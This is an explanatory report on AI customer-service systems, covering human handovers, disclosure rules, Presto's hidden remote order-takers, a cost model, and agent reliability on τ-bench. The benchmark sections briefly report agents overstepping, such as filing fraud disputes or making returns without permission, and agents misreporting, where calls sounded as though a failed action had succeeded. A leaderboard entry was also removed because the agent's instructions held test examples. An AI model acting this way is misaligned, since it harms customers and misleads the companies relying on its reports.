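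An employee who takes over from a chatbot needs the customer's name, the order number, the result of any identity check, the full transcript and a list of what the chatbot has already done. A language model can add a short summary, but it can invent details in the summary as easily as in a reply, so the list of completed actions should come from the shop's records. Without this information, the customer has to start again, and dashboards rarely show when this happens. A reviewer can find out by reading 100 handovers and counting how often the employee asked for something the customer had already provided.

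The shop should measure the wait from the moment the customer asks for a person and report long waits separately. If 90 customers wait one minute and ten wait 20 minutes, the average is still under three minutes. The shop should also track the share of customers who give up in the queue. At night, when nobody is on duty, the chatbot should tell customers so and arrange a callback.

Finally, one named employee should be responsible for the problem until the customer has a refund or a new parcel, even if the carrier has to investigate first. Otherwise the case can get stuck between the shop and the carrier while the dashboard shows a successful handover. Repeat contacts reveal this failure, and Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, counts customers who contact it again about the same issue within seven days.

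### How early a person should step in

In August 2024, Alibaba ran an experiment on Taobao, its main marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats from 647 customer service workers. Alibaba randomly assigned some workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standard requests and to handle all other chats themselves. The rest worked without the agent. Monitoring software alerted the supervisors when a request was too hard for the agent or a customer seemed frustrated, and they could also step in without an alert.

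People took over in 65% of the 11,069 chats that the AI agent handled, so the system was weak by late-2026 standards. The table compares these chats with similar ones that a person handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a request the agent couldn't handle | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
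| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (borderline) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

When the agent reached its limits and a person took over, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it throughout, but the customer was about as satisfied. The alerts about frustration tended to come late in the chat. After these alerts, workers replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought it was too late to rescue the conversation. Pay may have contributed, since Alibaba's quality bonus applied to the workers' other chats but apparently not to the kind the agent could take. However, the same workers made more effort when the alert was about a hard request, so pay can't be the whole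 explanation.

The figures probably overstate the harm done by late handovers. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but it didn't randomize which customers became frustrated, and some of them would have been annoyed with a person too. Even so, a company loses little by handing a customer over after the second failed attempt instead of waiting for them to get angry.

Customers also gave low ratings when nobody stepped in, although they came back no more often than other customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked the agent's style of communication. All these chats would count as successes in a containment rate.

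A later handover may not repair all the damage. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment and found that AI callers collected substantially less than people did. When people took over after six days, they closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss other payments. People who owe money often don't want the call, so the result may not apply to customers who are asking for help.

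### Why customers avoid a bot that may pass them on

Customers who expect a handover may not want to start with the bot. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Chatbots had solved the problem in 34% to 42% of cases, and human agents in about 79% to 87%. But more than three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, while most customers who spoke to an agent had waited longer.

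In the main experiment, participants repeatedly chose between queuing for a person who was certain to solve the problem and starting at once with a bot that might fail and send them to the queue. They then had to sit through three of their choices in real time, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

In a typical choice, the person took 40 seconds, half of it waiting. The bot took 20 seconds, and a failure added another 40. If the bot succeeded half the time, the expected time was the same for both:

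expected time with the bot = 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds

At a success rate of 75%, the bot's expected time fell to 30 seconds, so anyone who only wanted to save time should have chosen it. When the bot was faster on average, people still chose it 10 to 70 percentage points less often than they would have if they cared only about saving time.

Participants disliked the two-stage process more than they disliked bots. They avoided it even when the screen mentioned neither bots nor people and they knew exactly how long both stages would take. In a separate test where both options had the same two stages and the same success rate, 51 of 100 people chose the one that started with a chatbot. Dislike of bots played a part when the waits were longer, and it grew slightly when real people answered the live chat.

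Showing the average total time for each option raised the bot's share by up to 20 points when waits were longer. When waits were short, a bot that admitted when it couldn't help did five to ten points better than one that always offered a solution. Kagan and colleagues also calculated that more customers would try the bot if those it failed to help got a shorter wait for a person. A shop could combine these ideas in its greeting: "Delivery questions usually take a minute. If I can't help, you'll move ahead in the queue for a person." The laboratory waits lasted only seconds, so a company should measure the effect on its own customers.

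### Telling customers that they are talking to a bot

The best-known evidence against telling customers they're talking to a bot comes from sales calls. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers got a call from either a bot or a human worker. A bot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%, which is like a drop from 10% to about 2%. Customers were curt with the disclosed bot and thought it was less knowledgeable.

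More recent work also found a drawback to disclosure. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) had a dispatch platform's bot call 11,000 truck drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the bot identified itself at the start. Interjections and filler words made them over 5.6% more likely to respond, and still helped when the bot identified itself.

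Luo and colleagues counted purchases and Xu and colleagues counted responses, so the drop from 80% to 11% doesn't prove that people have got used to bots. The drivers also had a reason to stay on the line, since the calls could lead to work. A customer who contacts a company with a problem has an even stronger reason, so labelling the bot should put off fewer people in customer service than in cold calling.

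Many people may also now assume that they are chatting with a bot, and a label changes little for customers who already expect one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion, 29.5% of participants who had seen no AI label said afterwards that they had seen one.

### Angry customers and humanlike bots

Giving a bot a name and a face can backfire with angry customers. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues asked 201 people to imagine that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip. Some read a version with extra delays and time on hold, written to make them angry. Everyone then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", a bot that had a face and called itself "I".

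Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain bot 2.58. Participants who read the neutral version rated Jamie slightly higher, 3.44 against 3.16, but that difference could be due to chance. In a similar experiment with a sad story, people clearly preferred Jamie.

The paper also analysed almost 35,000 rated chats from a telecoms company's bot in 2016 and 2017. Angry customers who addressed the bot by name were less satisfied. This is weaker evidence, because using a bot's name is only a rough sign that someone sees it as human.

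The effect seems to come from disappointed expectations. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021), Crolic and colleagues' summary of the research, reports that the humanlike bot did no harm when it solved the problem or when participants had been told not to expect much. The summary recommends a plain bot for complaints.

Current systems solve far more problems than the bots in these studies, so they should disappoint fewer people. The newer experiments don't settle whether giving a bot a name and a face still annoys angry customers. The Taobao results confirm only that a chat is hard to rescue once the customer is angry. But the advice to use a plain name on the complaints page is still worth following, because it has no downside.

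Some upset customers may prefer software. For *AI in Debt Collection* (2026), people in 11 European countries read a description of a debt-collection call from either a person or an AI system. They felt less judged by the AI, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. Reading about a call is much less stressful than getting one, but the finding is a reason to ask distressed customers whether they want to speak to a person.

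### What customers prefer and what satisfies them

About 80% of consumers would rather speak to a human order taker than to AI, according to research by the advisory firm Metrigy reported in *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems* (Hong, 2026). Only about 22% prefer AI agents, while businesses believe roughly 40% do. Yet mystery shoppers have been about as satisfied at AI drive-throughs as at ordinary ones.

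Differences between the questions explain part of the conflict, since a customer can be satisfied with a quick order and still prefer a person. Hong's 80% may also not be about restaurants, because it matches a figure from a survey about customer service in general. Metrigy (2026) surveyed 503 adults in the United States and Canada in November 2025 and found that 84.7% preferred a person, and 80.1% still did if they were assured that the AI agent would resolve their issue.

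Novelty doesn't explain the shoppers' satisfaction well, because satisfaction was no lower in the two later rounds of visits than in the first.

Low stakes are a better explanation, since a driver can get a wrong drink replaced at the window. Consumers in Metrigy's survey were fairly open to AI agents for shipping confirmations and appointments, but 77.5% wanted a person for billing inquiries. Companies often misjudge this. In a separate Metrigy survey, 53.6% of IT leaders thought AI handled billing better than people.

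Experience also changes what people choose. In the test by Kagan and colleagues, participants who tried both options split almost evenly between them when the two performed equally well. Survey respondents may doubt that the AI agent would solve their problem, even when told it would. Many customers are also happy to use AI tools they choose themselves. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that they were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool for a customer service problem as the company's own chatbot.

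But experience can also count against AI, as the low ratings on Taobao show. In the same Gartner survey, only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, according to IT-Online. If a chatbot disappoints 2,000 customers, about 1,460 may refuse to use it again, even if the company has since fixed it.

Gartner reports that 87% of surveyed customers said it was essential to be able to reach a person when a company uses generative AI, which is a strong reason for companies to offer handovers.

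### The right to reach a person

Spain has turned that demand into law. Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) covers companies that provide water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms or financial services, although sector rules take precedence for telecoms and financial services. It also covers other companies that sell to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law defines customer service as handling enquiries, complaints and faults, so it probably doesn't cover taking orders at a drive-through, but it does cover handling complaints about the food.

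Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) explains that companies can't make an automated system their only channel. On the phone, they have to connect at least 95% of customers who ask for a person within three minutes, on average, and a dissatisfied customer can demand a supervisor. The option to speak to a person must be available from the main menu and at any point in the conversation, and a company can't cut callers off because the wait is long, according to the law firm Monlex (2026).

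The queue in which ten of 100 customers wait 20 minutes would break this rule, despite its short average wait. But a company could meet the target and still neglect its busiest hour. If 1,000 customers ask for a person in a month and 40 wait too long, 96% get through in time, even if all 40 called on Monday mornings.

The law's preamble gives companies six months from its entry into force to adapt. The binding deadline is in the transitional provision, so a company should check that provision before relying on the six months.

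The European Union's rule, Directive 2023/2673, is narrower. It covers financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan taken out online, but not a complaint about a missing parcel. Arthur Cox's *Distance Marketing Reforms* explains that if the seller uses a chatbot or automated advice, the customer must be able to get a person's help before signing. The directive has applied since June 19, 2026, according to the dates in EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Each member state has to write it into its own law, and Ireland did so in 2026, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New Rights for Financial Services Consumers Introduced* (2026).

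In the United States, a similar right has only been proposed. The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would require companies to tell customers at the outset that they are dealing with AI, and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States. Companies would also have to certify to the Federal Trade Commission each year that they comply with the disclosure rules, according to the National Law Review. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 29, 2025, the last action on its official record. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

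## Counting the cost of human fallback

A company that lets customers reach a person has to pay someone to be available. Some sellers of conversational AI also use their own workers behind the scenes, and the buyer may not know about them. The best-documented case is Presto Automation, a California company that sold a drive-through ordering system called Presto Voice to Carl's Jr., Hardee's and Checkers.

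### Who took Presto's orders

Presto used to sell tablets that let restaurant customers pay at the table. It moved into voice ordering around 2021, as it prepared to go public through a merger with a listed shell company. The merger closed in September 2022, and investors put in about $55.5 million alongside it.

*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the system worked. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on software from another company, Hi Auto. Presto then began installing its own version. Software transcribed the driver's words for a remote worker, usually in the Philippines or India, who entered the order. Software then read back a confirmation. This version couldn't process any order without a worker.

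In June 2023, Presto began testing a version that could enter some orders by itself. Workers still entered about 70% of orders at the test sites until at least December.

In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed to investors that its system eliminated human order taking. It also advertised a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but this counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Presto counted an order as free of intervention even if a worker in the Philippines had typed in all of it. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* reports that in August 2023 the company was still claiming that the system took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention".

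Some executives had objected to this internally. In January 2023, one complained that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected the record in stages after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Presto Automation's *Prospectus Supplement* (November 2023) disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a remote worker. A month later, Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023) explained that this figure applied only to the few sites testing the newest version. At all other sites using Presto's own technology, remote workers entered every order. Restaurant staff also had to step in for an average of 15% of orders, so most sites probably fell short of 95% even by Presto's narrow definition.

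By March 2024, Presto Automation's software was entering 46% of orders by itself at the 55 most advanced sites, according to the company's *Form 10-Q* (2024). Presto's own technology was live at 163 sites. If all of them were equally busy, the software entered about 16% of all orders by itself, and people still supervised those orders.

### What the regulator found and what became of the business

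In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors by presenting Hi Auto's technology as its own, claiming to eliminate human order taking, and reporting intervention rates that left out the remote workers. It also found that Presto had no established process for checking its filings. The main violation required only negligence, so the SEC didn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive.

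The SEC ordered Presto not to break the rules again. The settlement was non-monetary, as Perera (2025) reported in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, and Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC considered the company's finances, corrections and cooperation.

By then, Presto had collapsed. In the first three months of 2024, Presto Voice brought in $0.8 million, while the company as a whole made an operating loss of $15.3 million. In August, Presto borrowed $650,000 from an investor, partly to pay its staff, according to *Presto Automation faces liquidity crisis, stock delisting* (2024). Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares the same month. Food On Demand reported that Presto defaulted on a loan and its lender foreclosed.

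A group led by Remus Capital, an existing shareholder, won the company's assets at an auction in December 2024 and renamed the business Presto Phoenix (Presto, 2025). The remote workers were only one of the company's problems. It was also losing its tablet business, which had provided almost all its revenue, and paying heavy interest and legal bills.

The new company has done better, with 12 restaurant brands as customers by January 2026, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto raises $10M to fuel its AI drive-thru system*. Krishna Gupta, a co-founder, said order accuracy had improved but declined to give a figure. Presto raised another $10 million in September, according to QSR Web's *Presto raises $10M to expand drive-thru Voice AI technology* (2026).

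### Why hidden human work misleads buyers and investors

A restaurant that tested Presto's system in early 2023 was testing how well remote workers could enter orders. If the seller later replaces those workers with software, the test results no longer apply, even if the product keeps the same name. Presto later introduced Pure AI, a version without remote workers that passes orders it can't process to restaurant employees, according to Verdict Foodservice. Removing the remote workers saves Presto money, but the restaurant's staff have to finish those orders.

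A low price can also mislead buyers about what the software costs to run. In December 2023, Presto projected annual revenue of $17.6 million from 1,270 restaurants, or about $1,155 a month from each. For a restaurant open 15 hours a day, that is about $2.57 an hour. Presto had to pay for remote workers, computing and support out of that, so it could hardly make money unless each worker served several restaurants at once. The company expected to break even on a typical restaurant once half the restaurant's orders needed no worker. A buyer who assumed the software was cheap to run risked a price rise or the supplier's bankruptcy.

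The hidden human work meant that investors were buying a different kind of business. A software company can usually add a customer at little extra cost, but if people enter every order, doubling the number of restaurants nearly doubles the wage bill. Investors could infer from a 95% non-intervention rate that people handled five orders in every 100, but people handled every order at most of Presto's own sites.

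Remote human work is not deceptive in itself. Tarro openly sells restaurants a 24-hour phone service in which a team in the Philippines takes orders and payments. The company had 3,500 customers at the end of 2024 and kept about half its revenue after direct costs, according to *Tarro's Hybrid AI-Human Ordering*, from the investment research firm Sacra.

Arc, a newer competitor in drive-through ordering, uses a better measure than Presto did. According to Fortune (2026), Arc checks whether the AI finished the order without human help and whether the food matched what the customer asked for. Arc claims to get more than 95% of orders right, but that figure comes from the company selling the system.

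A buyer can ask any seller how many of the last 1,000 orders had a person entering, correcting or listening to them, whether in the restaurant or elsewhere. The count should include listening because a worker assigned to one restaurant costs the same per hour whether they type in its orders or only supervise. The contract should require the seller to give notice before it changes how much of the work people do.

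### When AI is cheaper than a person

To find out whether a system saves money, a company has to count the cost of handovers and mistakes as well as software. This comparison uses the following terms, with invented values.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cost of the system per conversation, including those it hands over | $0.50 |
| c | Cost of a person handling a conversation | $6 |
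| r | Extra cost of a handover, such as time spent reading the transcript | $1 |
| h | Share of conversations handed to a person | 30% |
| e | Error rate when a person handles the conversation | 5% |
| f | Error rate when the AI finishes the conversation | 10% |
| L | Average loss per error, such as a refund | $20 or $100 |

If people handle everything, the average conversation costs

human-only cost = c + eL

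If the AI answers first, it costs

AI-first cost = a + h(c + r + eL) + (1 − h)fL

The company pays for the AI system in every conversation. In a fraction h of them, a person takes over, and the company also pays for their work, the handover and any errors they make. In the rest, the only additional cost comes from the AI's errors.

When an error costs $20:

human-only cost = 6 + 0.05 × 20 = $7.00

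AI-first cost = 0.50 + 0.3 × (6 + 1 + 1) + 0.7 × 0.10 × 20 = $4.30

When an error costs $100:

human-only cost = 6 + 0.05 × 100 = $11.00

AI-first cost = 0.50 + 0.3 × (6 + 1 + 5) + 0.7 × 0.10 × 100 = $11.10

The same system saves $2.70 per conversation in the first case and loses 10 cents in the second. The two services cost the same when

L = [(1 − h)c − a − hr] / [(1 − h)(f − e)] = 3.40 / 0.035 = about $97

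The numerator is what the company saves before counting errors, and the denominator is the number of extra errors the AI makes per conversation. If the AI makes no more errors than people do, the size of the loss from each error does not affect which service is cheaper.

A company should do this calculation separately for each type of request. A wrong answer about opening hours may cost almost nothing, while one about a cancelled flight could easily cost more than $97. If the company uses a single average for both, it could lose money on automated flight questions without noticing.

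When errors are expensive, accuracy matters much more than the price of the software. If each error costs $100, free software would save 50 cents per conversation, but halving the AI's error rate would save $3.50. Handing over more conversations can also help. If a more cautious system hands over 45% of conversations and makes errors in only 4% of those it finishes, the cost per conversation falls from $11.10 to $8.10 when an error costs $100, but rises from $4.30 to $4.54 when an error costs $20.

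The $1 for a handover is realistic if employees get the full transcript. The Taobao chats ran 19% longer after a handover for a hard request and 41% longer when the customer was frustrated, which would add $1.14 or $2.46 to a $6 conversation. The calls left to staff may also be harder than average, so the company should measure their cost instead of using its old average.

### What a resolution and a human contact cost

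Most sellers publish a price per resolution, but their prices aren't directly comparable. The table uses list prices from Fin's *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison*, except for HubSpot's price, which comes from Sacra's *Bundling Compresses Standalone AI Pricing*. Fin competes with the other three, so a buyer should check their prices with each company.

| Seller | Price in 2026 | Cost per conversation if 70% are resolved |
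|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | $0.50 per resolved conversation | $0.35 |
| Fin | $0.99 per outcome | $0.69 |
| Zendesk | $1.50 per resolution, or $2.00 without a commitment | $1.05 or $1.40 |
| Salesforce | $2.00 per conversation | $2.00 |

The last column shows the seller's part of *a* in the formula. Salesforce's list price applies to every conversation, so a buyer with a 70% resolution rate pays about $2.86 for each resolved conversation. Fin's price page in October 2025 also listed a minimum of 50 resolutions a month, or $49.50.

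Zendesk and Salesforce also charge monthly fees for each employee who uses their software, starting at $55 for Zendesk and $175 for Salesforce. A company that already pays these fees can leave them out of the comparison, but one that switches suppliers to get the AI should include them.

The cost per conversation should also include the company's own costs. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists governance controls, document retrieval and the software that coordinates the system's parts. If these cost $5,000 a month, they add 50 cents to each conversation when there are 10,000 a month, but $5 when there are 1,000. A system that saves a large company money may therefore lose money for a small one.

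Reliable prices for human contacts are harder to find. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* gives roughly $10 to $15 for each resolution by a person. A company can get a better figure from its own payroll. If an employee costs $30 an hour, including benefits, equipment and idle time, and finishes five conversations an hour, each conversation costs $6.

Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 a resolution by generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore workers cost per resolution. It expects data centres to become more expensive, sellers to stop subsidising their prices and companies to give AI more complicated work. At least one seller, HubSpot, is still competing on price and introduced a price of 50 cents in April 2026. But sellers can change their prices much faster than a company can rebuild a call centre.

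The next table shows how large the average loss per error can be before AI-first service stops saving money. The other inputs are the same as in the worked example.

| AI price | Human cost | AI-first is cheaper if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| $0.99 per resolution | $10 | $172 |
| $2.00 per conversation | $10 | $134 |
| $0.99 per resolution | $3 | $32 |
| $3.00 per resolution | $3 | Never cheaper |

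In the last row, the AI costs as much per resolution as the person it replaces, and the company still has to pay for handovers. Even if errors cost nothing, AI-first service would cost 30 cents more per conversation.

Gartner also predicts that rules on customers' access to a person will raise the number of conversations involving staff by 30% by 2028. If this raised the handover rate in the worked example from 30% to 39%, AI-first service would cost $4.84 instead of $4.30 when an error costs $20. The system would still save money, but the company would need 30% more staff time for handovers than it had planned.

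### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes staff costs only after a handover. At a drive-through, however, an employee may have to listen to every order over a headset to know when to step in, while also packing food or taking payments. This monitoring can use up most of the savings, because taking an order already costs little.

Suppose an employee earns $18 an hour and spends one minute on each order, which costs the restaurant 30 cents. At Presto's projected price of $1,155 a month, the software would cost about 13 cents per order for a restaurant with roughly 2,000 orders a week, a volume similar to that of a Bojangles restaurant. The restaurant would save about 11 cents per order if staff took over 16% of orders, each handover cost an extra 10 cents, and error rates stayed the same. If listening in also took a third of an employee's attention during that minute, it would add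 10 cents per order and reduce the saving to less than 1 cent.

PYMNTS reports that interventions have become rarer at Checkers & Rally's, which should reduce employees' need to listen. But a restaurant saves that listening time only if its employees can take off the headset and wait for an alert.

The formula also assumes that the company stops paying for human work it no longer needs. In the $20 example, the AI finishes 70% of conversations, so by the formula the company saves an average of $4.20 in human costs per conversation. If it can cut only a third of that, because the same people still have to be on shift, it saves $1.40. The software, handovers and extra errors cost $1.50 per conversation, so the company loses 10 cents on each one.

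Restaurants often need the same people on site even with conversational AI. A fried-chicken chain using Hi Auto said it would still be looking to hire 1,200 to 1,400 people even if all its restaurants had the system, according to Intel's *Lee’s Famous Reinvents the Drive-Thru*. A chain that short of staff benefits by getting more done with the people it has. It should value the freed time by what employees do with it, such as serving cars faster, and not count their wages as savings.

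The formula also leaves out some benefits, such as extra sales and the lower staff turnover that Taco Bell reports, according to PYMNTS. Presto said in December 2023 that its system offered extras on about 80% of orders and that customers accepted 35% of those offers. Customers therefore accepted extras on about 28% of all orders. If each acceptance earned $1 in profit, the restaurant would gain about 28 cents per order, almost as much as the employee's time in the example. However, employees sell extras too, so the restaurant should count only the increase over what they would have sold. Arc claims that its system raises the average bill by 4% to 5%, which a restaurant could check by comparing similar sites with and without it.

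Repeat contacts make a poor system look cheap because each attempt counts as a separate conversation. If 1,000 problems lead to 1,200 conversations at $4.30 each, the cost per problem is $5.16. Fin can also charge for a conversation that the customer abandons without replying, and if that customer phones the next day, the company pays again for the same problem. To find these repeat contacts, the company has to match customers across chat, email and phone. It can then divide the total cost by the number of problems solved.

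Lost customers can be the largest cost in the calculation. A company may set the loss per error at $20 because that is its average refund. But if a typical customer would have brought in $800 in future profit, and one error in ten drives a customer away, each error costs another $80 on average. The loss per error is then $100, and the system no longer saves money.

Some customers also leave because they dislike dealing with the system, even when it makes no errors. If the company loses an $800 customer this way in one of every 500 conversations, the average cost is $1.60 per conversation, more than half of the $2.70 saving. The company can estimate this loss by randomly sending some customers straight to a person and comparing how much the two groups buy over the following months.

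## Setting the reliability required before the system acts alone

Errors usually do more harm when a company lets its system act as well as talk. A drive-through customer can correct a misheard order before paying. But if an AI agent cancels the wrong flight, the airline may sell the seat to someone else before anyone notices. An action also takes more steps than an answer, and the agent can make a mistake at any of them.

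### Why long tasks fail so often

To move a customer to a later flight, an agent has to identify the customer, find the booking, read the fare rules, search for seats, work out the price difference, get the customer's agreement, charge the right card, change the booking, send a confirmation and tell the customer what it has done. If it gets each of these ten steps right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the whole task is

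0.99^10 = 90%

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of completing a ten-step task, assuming errors are independent. To complete 99% of these tasks, it has to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

These figures are calculated as if errors were independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, but real errors often aren't. With ten steps at 95% each, the success rate could be as high as 95% if all the errors fell in the same 5% of conversations, or as low as 50% if no conversation had more than one.

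Ray and colleagues found that errors in phone calls tend to cluster, because a failed identity check blocks every later step. An early action can also rule out a later one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer who wanted to exchange two items from an order at a shop that allowed only one exchange per order. The agent exchanged the first item straight away, so it couldn't exchange the second.

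Agents can recover from some mistakes. If an agent enters a payment method that isn't on the customer's account, the shop's software can return an error and let the agent try again. A company can therefore make long tasks more reliable without a better model by having its software reject invalid entries.

### Measuring repeated success with pass^k

One successful test doesn't show that an agent will succeed at the same task tomorrow. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all of k separate attempts. For a task with a 90% success rate, the chance of eight successes in a row is

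pass^8 = 0.9^8 = 43%

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, averaged over the tasks:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but squaring overestimates pass^2 on average. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of every task.

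A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. In Toloka's *TAU manufacturing*, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) passed 60% of tasks at least once in five runs but only 6% in all five. A programmer can run a model five times and keep the best answer, but a company can't do this with refunds because each run could send money to a customer.

Most customers ask only once, so the ordinary success rate determines how many requests fail. Pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same request in all k attempts, helps show whether the company can avoid those failures. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. One always completes nine of ten equally common kinds of request and always fails at the tenth. Its pass^8 is 90%, and the company can send the tenth kind to staff. The other has a 10% chance of failing at any request, so its pass^8 is 43% and the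 company has no obvious group of requests to send to staff.

### How τ-bench works

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written company policy and software tools for reading and changing a database. One simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it makes the return, changes nothing else in the database and gives Davis both figures, $54.04 and $41.64.

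A program can grade this because only one final state of the database is correct. But an agent that makes the right return without asking for the customer's permission passes, even though it broke the shop's policy.

In 2024, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8), so the model must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

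Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's retail failures. In 55%, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it chose the wrong kind of action, and in 19% it completed only part of the request. Without the written policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell by only four points in retail but by 22 in the airline tasks, where the rules were more complicated. Its retail score therefore came mostly from common sense, so a company with unusual rules should write tests that an agent can't pass on common sense alone.

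The airline score also suffered from faults in the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Other published scores were too high. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

### What agents could do in 2026

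By spring 2026, leading models routinely completed more than 80% of the retail, airline and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Sierra, which created τ-bench, had by then added a harder banking test. The agent has to search 698 documents, and an average task requires information from 18.6 of them and 9.5 calls to software tools.

The best model completed 25.5% of the banking tasks in March 2026 and 37.4% in May. By December, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reported in March that agents succeeded only about 40% of the time even when given the exact documents they needed, so searching is only part of the difficulty. Many models also completed the right actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute for a customer who needed a replacement card.

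The May leader, GPT-5.5, had a pass^4 of 20.6%, about ten times what it would have been if all the tasks were equally hard. A bank using it could look for the kinds of request it completes every time and leave the rest to staff.

Voice agents have also improved quickly, but their latest τ-Voice scores may not be comparable with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis now uses a new version, τ-Voice 2.0. Averages also hide weak areas. With noise and accents, the OpenAI model Ray and colleagues tested completed 45% of retail calls but only 21% of telecom calls.

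Agents do better on simple jobs. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants asked voice agents to do tasks such as ordering takeout. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed the most tasks, 94.7%. Participants most liked talking to a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which completed only 74.6%. Some conversations sounded as though the action had gone through when it had failed, so a company that chose an agent by listening to calls could easily pick the wrong one.

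### Reliability and capability

A model can complete more tasks than its predecessor and still behave unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues measured the two separately for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and changed the format of the data. They scored consistency on each task from the success rate p:

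consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a company needs to know the success rate as well.

Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on a test of general office and research tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many were still sensitive to wording. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription", and a company can test this cheaply by rewording its test requests.

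The newest models tested broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their results better. The closer match helps with handovers, because a company can send low-confidence cases to staff. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. The customer-service results come from only 26 airline tasks, because the researchers left out the faulty ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. The study is therefore less useful for judging how reliable current models are than for showing that greater capability doesn't always make a model more reliable.

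### What simulated customers miss

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

Most simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give a name, email address and order number at once, whereas people waited for the agent to ask. The simulated callers in τ-Voice are more patient than real callers and have perfect memories.

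People also disagreed with the automatic check. They thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of the conversations that passed the check, and that it had succeeded in 71% of those that failed. Neither judgement is enough by itself, because a customer may be happy with a refund before finding out that it went to the wrong card.

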